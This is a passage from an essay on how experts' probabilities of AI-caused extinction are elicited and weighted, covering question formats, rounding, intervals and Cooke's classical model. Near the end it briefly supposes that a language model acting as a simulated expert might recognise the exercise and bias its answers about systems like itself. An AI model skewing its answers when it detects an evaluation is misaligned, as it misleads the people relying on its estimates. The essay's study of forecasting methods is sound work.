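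Karger gave an example of this from a New York Times podcast. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger recalled, she said she had to be an optimist, so her answer would be on the low side, not zero but maybe 15%.

### Whether experts are any less suggestible

The public's first answer was close to those of the domain experts and superforecasters in the tournament, whose median probabilities of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% and 0.38% respectively. Karger said in 2024 that this resemblance should give pause to anyone who relies on those figures. At that time, the institute had not yet tried the second format on either group.

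The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers and superforecasters. Many AI researchers have thought about the risk for years before anyone asks them for a number, whereas most of the people on Prolific probably made up an answer on the spot. Superforecasters are practised at turning beliefs into probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that a much smaller one would still matter. If the format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

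The format also affects how people read the numbers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on how audiences understand statistics, reports that people generally find "a 5% chance" less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20 people". This matches the direction of the institute's result. If "1 in 50" sounds more alarming than "2%", someone expressing the same faint worry in both formats has to give a lower probability when answering in odds. This effect is unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000, so the examples probably account for most of the difference.

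The review recommends giving the same figure in several formats. It suggests frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. A newspaper following that advice would compare Hubinger's "more than 1,000 in 10,000" with LeCun's "less than 1 in 10,000".

### Why low probabilities tend to come out too high

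Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that AI researchers overestimate tail risks because of who they are and whom they want to impress. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in people without those motives. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises several decades of research showing that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, underestimate that of very likely ones, and avoid stating probabilities close to 0 or 1. Averaging several people's answers doesn't necessarily help, because the average can also be too moderate.

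Part of the explanation is an end-of-scale effect, which the paper credits to Baron and colleagues (2014). An estimate of a small probability can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Suppose the true chance of some accident is 0.5%, and three people estimate it at 0.05%, 0.5% and 5%. None of them is biased towards alarm, and the two wrong estimates are each off by a factor of ten. But the average is 1.85%, nearly four times the true chance, because the high error adds 4.5 percentage points and the low one subtracts only 0.45.

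So a listener should expect some inflation in small probabilities, even from people who are honest and calm. These findings describe people in general, so the amount to expect from an AI researcher is uncertain. The same pull towards the middle lowers probabilities near the top of the scale, so if Yudkowsky shares the general habit, his ">95%" understates how sure he is.

*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read murder scenarios where the defendant's DNA matched the evidence. The defendant claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

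Someone who has spent five years writing scenarios of AI takeover can imagine many of them, while a researcher who has spent that time making chatbots answer faster may struggle to imagine one. If AI researchers are like the jurors, the first person will give a higher probability than the second even when they agree on every fact. The experiments don't show which of the two is closer to the truth, because how easily someone can imagine an event is poor evidence of whether it will happen.

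Specialists have trouble with the methods as well as with the numbers. The urn of red balls is a neat way to define a probability, but researchers who tried similar methods on doctors had a hard time. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), a project on cancer of the oesophagus asked medical specialists for a large number of probabilities in several ways:

- The specialists marked their answers on a line that showed only 0, 0.5 and 1, which gave them little to go by. They put several probabilities on the same line, and seemed to space the marks out so that they looked nice.
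- They tried to imagine 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics. This was demanding or impossible, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands.
- They compared medical outcomes with lotteries, and often found the lotteries very hard to conceive of because the situations were so rare or unethical.

These experts were answering questions about their own field of medicine. Asking AI researchers to choose between betting on drawing a red ball and betting on an AI catastrophe is unlikely to go more smoothly.

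### Practising on wasps and lightning

Researchers can find out which formats work by asking about rare events whose probabilities they already know. Karger demonstrated this on Rodriguez during the interview by asking for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He told her the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and revised her answer to one in 70,000. The right answer is around one in 50,000, so a single comparison reduced her error from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4.

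The known probability raised her estimate, whereas the list of examples had lowered the public's estimates of extinction. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that examples don't always lower people's answers, but it is only one person answering one question. Karger said he didn't know whether comparisons help on average, or even whether people do better by thinking hard than by answering quickly.

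The institute had begun a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, to settle such questions. After the first few hundred people, some ways of asking for low probabilities were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. At that point, he said, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Even a question format that worked perfectly would solve only part of the problem. Rodriguez improved because she knew something about both stings and lightning and could put them in order. A better format is worth having because it can help people express what they know about AI on a scale they understand. But it can't supply knowledge they lack, so someone who is mistakenly sure that superintelligence would be harmless will only state that mistake more precisely.

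### Small changes to the event

The wording of a question can also change which event people are estimating. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median risk estimate afterward was 70%.

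That is 35 times the public's 2%, but the two surveys used different questions. The Harvard question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and it was about the result of "unimpeded AI development". That condition alone could account for a large difference. Suppose an attendee thinks the risk is 70% if nobody impedes AI development and 10% if governments do, and considers each course equally likely. Her overall probability is 40%, so it would be wrong to report her p(doom) as 70%. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the book, so the median is a poor guide to what anyone else thinks.

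Changing the question can make a disagreement almost disappear. In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. A p(doom) given without a date could be an answer to either question.

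### Round numbers, and what rounding costs

Forecasters tend to choose round numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015, in the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters. Of these forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were other multiples of five. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) counted how many different probabilities each person used over a year. The average was 22 in the second year and 30 in the third and fourth, compared with 21 for someone who used every multiple of five and no other numbers.

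Rounding to multiples of five distorts small probabilities the most. A person who rounds this way and believes that extinction has a 1% chance must either call it impossible or say 5%, five times what they believe.

Elsewhere on the scale, rounding loses something only if the finer distinctions were informative. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, doubted that they are, asking what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". To test this, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. With three bins, for instance, every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%. They chose the bins to match the vague language that intelligence analysts use, such as "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence.

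| Bins | Untrained individuals | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15.0% worse | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |
| Three | 5.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Seven of equal width | 0.5% worse | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |

These are averages over 380 questions, and a few questions push up the superforecasters' figures. Their median losses were 142%, 55% and 10%. The percentages are also large because superforecasters' original penalties were small. If a superforecaster says 1% and the event doesn't happen, rounding her forecast to about 7% makes her penalty roughly 50 times larger, though it is still tiny.

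Lowenthal was therefore wrong about the best forecasters and closer to right about the rest. Friedman and colleagues also estimated the smallest number of bins into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters needed 11.3 on average, and an otherwise average forecaster needed about four. An hour's training in probability and working in a team each raised the number. It was also higher for people who answered more questions, but partly because more answers make small losses easier to detect. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers took forecasting skill into account, so we should be wary of assuming that one AI researcher's 10% differs meaningfully from another's 5% just because they have mathematical training.

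The results for low probabilities are the most relevant to p(doom)s. Among forecasts between 0 and 14%, Friedman and colleagues found that rounding them all to the middle of that range made superforecasters' Brier scores 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it made the average score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. So on a typical question, the distinctions that ordinary forecasters drew between 2% and 10% did not improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it.

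We can't tell from this whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. The finest scale the researchers considered had steps of one percentage point, and when calculating the log score they changed every forecast of zero to 1%. The average forecast also came only 76 days before its question closed.

However, even a rough number is usually better than a phrase. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", by which the officer who wrote the report meant "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. An AI researcher who replaces "10%" with "a serious risk" could be misunderstood in the same way.

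### Intervals that can turn out wrong

Many people feel that a single number implies too much precision and prefer to give a range. For a measurable quantity, a range is an improvement, and a listener can check it. An expert might say she is 90% sure that between 20 and 60 AI models will pass some test next year. If 75 pass, the result falls outside her range. Over many questions, about 90% of her ranges should contain the true value. If far fewer do, her ranges are too narrow and she is overconfident.

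Detecting ranges that are too narrow takes far fewer questions than detecting inflated tiny probabilities. A well-calibrated expert who gives twenty 90% intervals should capture the truth about 18 times. The chance that she would capture it 12 times or fewer is about one in 2,400.

The usual way to obtain such intervals is to ask for fixed quantiles, as Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts does. The expert gives a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, describe an alternative that is popular in ecology, the four-step question format. It asks for:

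1. the lowest plausible value,
2. the highest plausible value,
3. the best estimate,
4. how confident the expert is that her interval will contain the truth.

According to Hemming and colleagues, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) found that this format reduces overconfidence compared with fixed quantiles. One plausible reason is that the expert no longer has to widen her range to fit a confidence level someone else chose, such as 90%. She picks limits that seem natural to her and may then say she is only 60% sure of them. Hemming and colleagues also report that the format has helped to get numbers from experts who dislike giving them.

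Ecologists often use the four questions as part of the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The organiser recruits a varied group. Each member investigates the question and answers it privately, then sees the others' answers and discusses them. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these, usually with equal weights. Groups of five to twelve people get most of the benefit. An earlier study had used this protocol to collect answers to thirteen questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and Hemming and colleagues worked with those answers.

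The private first round matters because it records what people thought before they heard each other. Public p(doom)s have no such round. Hubinger, for example, gave his "more than 10%" in reply to a colleague who had just told millions of people that AI could kill them all.

### A range for something that happens once

Musk and Hinton have both given 10% to 20% as their probability of disaster. This range differs from an interval for a quantity, as the fourth question of the four-step format shows. The question asks how confident the expert is that the range will contain the truth. Nobody can answer it here, because AI will either kill everyone or not, so the outcome will be 0 or 1, and both lie outside the range. Musk could defend his range after either outcome, by pointing out that he gave disaster up to 20% or that he gave safety at least 80%.

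Even a long series of such ranges is hard to judge. If someone says "10 to 20%" about 200 separate events and 90 of them happen, she was clearly wrong. But "5 to 50%" would have been right, and "0 to 100%" can never be wrong. Scoring people only on whether the frequency fell inside the range rewards them for giving wider, less informative ranges.

A speaker could mean several things by a range, and they differ in what a listener can do with them:

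- She may be vague. Offered the urn, she would bet on extinction against ten red balls and on a red ball against twenty, but couldn't choose in between.
- She may be thinking of several models of how AI will develop. If she gives two-thirds weight to a model that implies 10% and one-third to a model that implies 20%, her probability is 13.3%, and she could simply have said so.
- She may expect to change her mind, and think that her own figure a year from now will be between 10% and 20%.
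- She may have two outcomes in mind, such as 10% for extinction and 20% for any permanent loss of control. In that case she should give two numbers.

The third of these can be tested. If a researcher says she is 90% sure that her p(doom) next September will be between 10% and 20%, anyone can check that forecast by asking her in September. Her answer will show whether she understands how unsettled her own opinion is, though not whether her p(doom) is right.

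Another option is to state confidence separately, as Kestin and Soares asked their audience to do. Friedman and colleagues explain that probability describes how likely something is, while confidence describes how well supported that judgement is. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. People easily confuse the two. In 2017 the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the US election, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader couldn't tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or how good their evidence was.

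### When the width matters

The width of a probability range makes no difference to a single choice that has to be made now. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. One adviser is sure that the disaster has a 10% chance. Another thinks the chance is either 0 or 20% and considers the two equally likely. Both expect a loss of $10 billion without the precaution, so both should pay for it. Friedman and colleagues use the same principle in their rounding test, where a decision-maker can treat a range as its midpoint if every probability within it is equally plausible.

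But the midpoint is only right if every value in the range is equally plausible, and it can be far off when the range is wide. If an expert says "between 0.1% and 10%", the midpoint is about 5%. If she means that her uncertainty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.1% to 1% is as plausible as 1% to 10%, the average is about 2.1%. Asked for a typical value, she might well say 1%. A listener who hears only the two ends has to guess among figures that differ by a factor of five, so the expert should give her average as well.

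The width does matter when there is time to learn more. If research could reveal the true chance before the deadline, the first adviser would gain nothing from it, because she already knows the answer. The second would buy the precaution only if the chance turned out to be 20%. Her expected cost would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, so the research would be worth up to $2.5 billion to her. AI researchers therefore have a reason to report how unsure they are, even if the government's best policy today depends only on the average.

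Uncertainty about a probability also matters when the same risk recurs. If the chance of extinction is known to be 10% in every decade, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving a century. If that chance is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and is the same in every decade, the risk in the first decade is still 10%, but the chance of surviving the century is 55%.

The average of a range already takes its upper end into account, and the harm of extinction should be weighed separately from its probability. Some people would still plan for the upper end because extinction is too terrible to risk being wrong about. That counts the harm twice, and it would let an adviser justify almost any precaution by widening her range. Her opponents could argue against a ban on AI in the same way, by widening their range for the chance that it would prevent a cure for cancer.

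## Panels tested on questions with known answers, and weighting experts by performance

An organiser can test an expert's ranges on questions with known answers before relying on her other answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, built a method of structured elicitation around such tests in the late 1980s and called it the classical model. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), organisers have since used it in more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects from volcanoes to public health.

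Each expert answers the target questions, which the organiser needs help with, and about ten calibration questions, whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will. Experts who do better on the calibration questions get more weight in the panel's answers to the target questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a calibration question from a panel on food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200.

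A question like this tests whether people who know a subject also know the limits of their knowledge. Trivia questions, such as the population of Venice, can't replace it. Experts do no better than anyone else on them, and Colson and Cooke report that scores on them don't predict how well experts judge quantities in their own field.

### How ten answers become a weight

For each question, an expert states a low, middle and high value (her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles). If she is accurate, over many questions 5% of the true values will fall below her low value, 45% between her low and middle values, 45% between her middle and high values, and 5% above her high value.

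The statistical-accuracy score measures how well the true values fit this pattern. Let N be the number of calibration questions, and let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that fell into the four intervals. The analyst calculates

r = 2N [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)],

counting a term as zero if its share is zero. A perfect match gives r = 0, and worse matches give larger values. The score is the probability that an accurate expert would get an r at least this large through bad luck, which the analyst reads off the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Statisticians call such a probability a p-value. A score of 0.001 means that an accurate expert would do this badly only about one time in a thousand.

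An expert could do well on this score by giving enormously wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst finds the smallest range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If b₁ to b₄ are the shares of this background range that an expert's four intervals take up, her information on that question is

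0.05 ln(0.05/b₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/b₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/b₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/b₄).

Her information score is the average over all the questions. For quantities that people think about in orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the shares on a logarithmic scale instead.

Suppose Dora, Emil and Faye answer ten calibration questions. On one of them Dora says 30, 60 and 90, Emil says 74, 92 and 110, and Faye says 10, 22 and 34. Their answers run from 10 to 110, so if the true value also lies between those two numbers, the background range is 0 to 120. Dora's range covers half of it, which gives her an information score of 0.37. Emil and Faye have narrower ranges and score 0.84 and 1.20. For simplicity, assume each expert's average score over all ten questions equals their score on this one.

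| | True values below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 49% |
| Emil | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 51% |
| Faye | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 0 |

An expert's weight is proportional to her statistical accuracy multiplied by her information score, unless her accuracy is below a cut-off, here 0.05, in which case she gets no weight. Emil's ranges missed three of the ten true values and Dora's missed only one, but his were narrower, which gave him slightly more weight. Faye's ranges missed six. She has three times Dora's information but less than a three-hundredth of her accuracy, so she would have had almost no weight even without the cut-off. In real panels too, information usually varies by a factor of about three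 between experts and accuracy by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad misses.

Suppose the organiser wants to know the chance that some quantity will exceed a dangerous level, and Dora says 30%, Emil 10% and Faye 80%. The panel's answer is 40% with equal weights and about 20% with performance weights.

The cut-off encourages experts to report their true beliefs. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that it makes the product a proper score for experts who answer enough questions. The theory doesn't specify where to put the cut-off. Analysts usually try every possible level and keep the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the calibration questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

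Cooke also has a reason not to simply add up Brier scores. If someone gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses, her Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. A score that compares stated frequencies with observed ones would be different in the two cases.

With only ten questions, though, one answer can change an expert's weight a lot. If one of the four true values between Dora's low and middle values had instead fallen just below her low value, her accuracy score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.24, and her weight from 49% to about 25%. Cooke says that the number is a compromise to avoid wearing people out, and that ten questions can identify only gross differences between experts. The test can distinguish Faye from the other two, but it can't reliably distinguish Dora from Emil.

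### How real experts do

Many real experts resemble Faye. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 had a statistical-accuracy score above 0.05. If all of them had been accurate, about 304 would have scored above that level. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) later found that 133 of 516 experts in a larger set of 49 studies scored above 0.05, again about a quarter.

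The test is also fairly lenient. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss four true values can still score 0.10 if the misses and the hits are each split evenly between high and low. Reef specialists did a little better than most, but only 23 of 58 passed in the study by Hemming and colleagues.

A panel on the North American Great Lakes shows how much qualified people can differ in accuracy. Nine specialists estimated how much damage invasive species had done after arriving on ocean-going ships. They also answered 13 calibration questions on quantities such as the weight of the commercial fish catch in 2006, which government agencies had not yet published. The best specialist scored 0.45 on statistical accuracy and the worst about two in a billion. The worst also gave the narrowest ranges on the target questions. The final weighting counted only two specialists, one at 65% and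 the other at 35%.

Reputation doesn't seem to be a good substitute for testing experts. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched years of experience and publication records but not test performance. Weighting experts by citation counts has also produced panels with very poor accuracy. So a Turing Award or a senior post at an AI company is probably weak evidence that someone knows how uncertain to be.

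### Whether the weights beat a plain average

In the Great Lakes panel, the equally weighted combination scored 0.044 on statistical accuracy, and the performance-weighted one scored 0.93. Their middle estimates of the damage were similar, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

Performance weighting nearly always does better in this sort of comparison. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that it had the higher combined score (accuracy times information) in 32 of the 33 studies when each expert's weight was fixed across questions. Analysts more often use a version in which an expert's weight also depends on how narrow her range is on the particular question, and this version scored higher in 31 of the 33. In Cooke's update, performance weighting did better in 53 of the 58 studies.

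These are in-sample results, which means that the analysts judged the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's calibration questions and compared the two combinations on the rest. They repeated this for every possible way of dividing the questions. With ten questions there are 45 ways, each leaving two for the comparison.

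Performance weighting still won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, it would win at least that many only about one time in a thousand. But the typical ratio between the two combined scores fell from 3.36 in-sample to 1.44 out-of-sample. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weighting won in 42.

The performance-weighted panels' advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions in those 49 studies, they had an average accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equally weighted panels. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. In the earlier 33 studies, when analysts used at least half the questions to set the weights, the performance-weighted panels had about twice as much information, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Narrower ranges at a somewhat lower accuracy score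 are good for an agency estimating losses to fisheries, but less obviously good for someone worried about tail risks, because an equally weighted panel's wide ranges may include extreme possibilities that its one or two best-scoring members left out.

For people who only want a single best estimate, most of the gain comes from asking experts for ranges rather than from weighting them by performance. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted combination of their full distributions, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted combination. Performance weighting therefore reduced errors by a factor of only about 1.13 compared with equal weighting, and the comparison seems to be in-sample. On the beef question, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while the medians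 of both combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

In 13 of the 33 studies, the usual version of performance weighting gave one expert all the weight because adding anyone else didn't improve the panel's score. The best-scoring expert alone also typically beat the equally weighted panel in-sample, by a factor of 1.84. So one expert sometimes deserves all of a listener's trust, but the listener has to test a whole panel to find out which one.

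### The critics and Cooke's replies

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to ask whether the weights would work on new questions. In 2008 he took 14 older studies, left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng ran the same kind of test on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but it disappeared when they extended the test to 40. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), they questioned whether calibration questions are worth the effort. They also found that both ways of combining a panel significantly outperformed its best expert, which is a reason not to rely too much on someone who came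 top on ten questions.

Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. He imagines two experts who predict coin tosses. One always gives heads an 80% chance and the other always gives it 20%, and the analyst weights them by how probable each one's forecasts made the actual results. After five heads and five tails they have equal weights, so together they give heads 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert does better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the weight of the second. The pair then gives heads 68% and the missing tail only 32%. Leaving out one of the heads likewise gives that head only 32%. The weighted pair therefore does worse than a plain average on every one of the ten tosses.

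His arithmetic is right, but he chose an exactly even result. If the same fair coin had landed heads seven times, leaving out one toss at a time would have made the weighted pair look better than the plain average by a factor of 1.6, even though neither expert deserves more weight. The test is noisy, but it isn't consistently unfair, because its average over all possible results of ten tosses is exactly the performance one should expect from weights set on nine.

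Cooke's other objections are stronger. Colson and Cooke note that Lin and Cheng didn't report checking their code against the standard software, and that some of their values differ a lot from the published ones. Removing a single question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more, which makes the results of such a test hard to interpret. But that sensitivity is equally a reason to be cautious about any weights set with ten questions.

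The differences between experts might be noise. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each of the 49 studies and randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the panel's members, repeating this 1,000 times. If no expert is consistently better than the others, the real panel's scores should resemble those of the shuffled panels. If some experts are consistently bad, shuffling spreads their misses across the panel and changes the pattern of scores. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions; chance would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that the differences might be only noise in about a fifth of the panels.

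I find this the most convincing evidence for testing experts, but like everything else in the record, it concerns calibration questions. Organisers later observed the answers to the target questions in only two of the 45 studies conducted up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed, because people ask experts about things they can't measure. So it is mostly an assumption that performance on calibration questions carries over to target questions.

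Performance weighting also can't make up for a lack of good experts, and in about a fifth of the 33 panels, no expert had an accuracy score above 0.05. In Cooke's update, a panel of five on antibiotic resistance in Spain had an accuracy score of about one in 80,000 with equal weights and still only one in 28,000 with performance weights. In a panel of 16 on political violence, perhaps the closest of these subjects to the politics of AI, equal weights beat performance weights even on the questions used to set the weights.

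Hemming and colleagues, who have no stake in the classical model, applied it to their reef experts and saw some signs of improvement. They concluded that there is "no a-priori guarantee" of a gain, and that the main benefit is being able to show that the chosen combination of judgments, whether weighted by performance or equally, did well on some test.

### Volcanoes and ice sheets

Panels have also used the classical model to assess the same danger repeatedly. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, it helped guide decisions throughout an eruption that lasted from 1995 to 2018. Colson and Cooke mention that the island's observatory has collected a wealth of data on its experts' performance, but they left it out of their comparison because the same people kept reappearing on the panels. That overlap makes a change in the estimates easier to interpret, because when mostly the same people answer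 similar questions under the same procedure, a new number is more likely to reflect a change in the volcano's behavior.

Two panels from 2012 and 2018 on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level are harder to compare, because the second had twice as many experts and five more calibration questions.

| | 2012 panel | 2018 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 20 |
| Calibration questions | 11 | 16 |
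| Accuracy with equal weights | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy with performance weights | 0.62 | 0.94 |

These accuracy scores, from Cooke, use the same questions that set the weights. On held-back questions, performance weights in the 2012 panel did slightly worse than equal weights. The ratio of their combined score to that of equal weights was 0.88.

The 2018 panel's weights were very unstable, even though its results seem to strongly favor performance weighting. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 possible sets of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

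This affects how far to trust a change between two panels' estimates. If the estimate of sea-level rise changed between 2012 and 2018, the cause could be new evidence about ice, the addition of ten participants, or a different person receiving most of the weight. An analyst could rule out the effect of weighting by recalculating both panels with equal weights, and the effect of membership by comparing only the people who sat on both. Someone who hears that a panel's estimate has doubled should ask for both calculations before concluding that the danger has doubled.

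### What an AI panel could be tested on

The classical model doesn't apply directly to a p(doom), because it tests ranges for quantities and extinction is a yes-or-no event. An organiser could still use calibration questions about AI to set weights, then average the panel's p(doom)s with them, as in the example with Dora, Emil and Faye. But the studies described above wouldn't support the result, because they tested combined judgments of quantities.

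Colson and Cooke say that the ideal question to put to experts is about something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans. Toxicologists can't run that experiment, but they have related measurements from other animals. Colson and Cooke rule out questions about the behaviour of a god, because no field has relevant measurements. Superintelligence falls between these cases. Researchers can measure how today's AI systems behave, but people who fear superintelligence disagree with those who don't about whether these measurements are as relevant to it as animal tests are to humans.

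The method also reveals very little about small probabilities. With ten questions, on average only 0.5 of the true values should fall above an accurate expert's 95th percentiles, and the test can't check anything further out. Two researchers who gave the same 95th percentile for the number of people AI accidents will kill next year would get the same accuracy score, even if they differed by a factor of a thousand on the chance that the number will exceed 800 million. Cooke deliberately chose an information score insensitive to the tails, because experts' judgments about them are so poorly constrained. So the classical model could expose a researcher whose ranges are much too narrow, but not one who habitually says 1% when she should say one in a million.

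The hardest problem is choosing the questions. Hemming and colleagues collect some advice on this:

- Answering should require the same knowledge as the target questions.
- The format should be similar too.
- Experts shouldn't be able to guess the answer easily, but should be able to reason about it.
- Predictions are better than questions about the past.
- At least two people who know the subject should check that the questions are fair.

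It's easy to write AI questions that meet all of these except the first. An organiser could ask how a new model will score on a programming test, how much computing power the largest training run of 2027 will use, or how often AI agents will disobey an instruction in a planned safety experiment. The answers would show who understands the pace of AI progress and how current systems behave. But nobody knows which questions, if any, would show who is right about superintelligence.

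The choice of test questions could decide the result. Questions about capabilities might favour people who expect fast progress, many of whom are also worried about catastrophe, while questions about how slowly businesses adopt new technology might favour sceptics. Cooke and colleagues say that even for ice sheets, the 2018 organisers spent more time agreeing on the best questions than producing them. For AI, both camps should at least have to agree on the questions before anybody knows the answers. The organiser could also calculate one set of weights from each camp's preferred questions. The choice hardly matters if the panel's p(doom) is 5% with one set and 6% with the other, but it largely determines the result if the figures are 1% and 20%.

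*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop at which 22 specialists discussed how to quantify catastrophic risks from AI. In the paper, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can check a model of these risks against past catastrophes, and that even near misses are poorly documented. They suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, some researchers run trials in which novices attempt a hacking challenge with or without AI. Modelers can compare the results with their assumptions about how much AI helps.

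Such trials would also make unusually good calibration questions. Before the results come out, each expert could give percentiles for how far access to the AI will raise the novices' success rate. The answer is a number, available within months, that bears directly on one step of a possible disaster. Such questions would work best for misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists. Jackson and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of the steps in an attack, while loss of control has no equivalent, so the measurable steps that lead to it are much harder to identify.

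The workshop's participants thought people who understand both AI and the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, were very scarce. Some were interested in using language models as simulated experts, which a few risk-modelling projects have already tried. A language model doesn't get tired, so an organiser could give it thousands of calibration questions, enough to test even small probabilities. The questions would have to be about future events, since a model may have seen the answers to older ones in training. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because language models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. A model that recognised the exercise might bias its answers.

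When a researcher with no test record gives a p(doom), a listener can start from the results in other fields, where about three-quarters of experts failed. I see no reason to expect AI researchers to do much better. Those results don't show whether their p(doom)s are too high or too low, but people whose ranges are too narrow tend to rule out things that then happen, and someone who puts doom below 0.01% or above 95% has nearly ruled out one outcome. The results are therefore a better reason to doubt LeCun's old figure, or Yudkowsky's, than to doubt a 10% or a 25%.

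## Forecasting tournaments: whether short-run accuracy identifies whom to trust on long-run risk

Cooke's panels test experts on about ten questions each. Forecasting tournaments can ask many more, all about future events, and rank people by accuracy. Tetlock began collecting such records in the 1980s. In his first large study, nearly 300 experts on politics and economics made tens of thousands of predictions over about two decades. On average they barely beat random guessing, and they did worse than simple statistical rules. They were also less accurate the further ahead they predicted.

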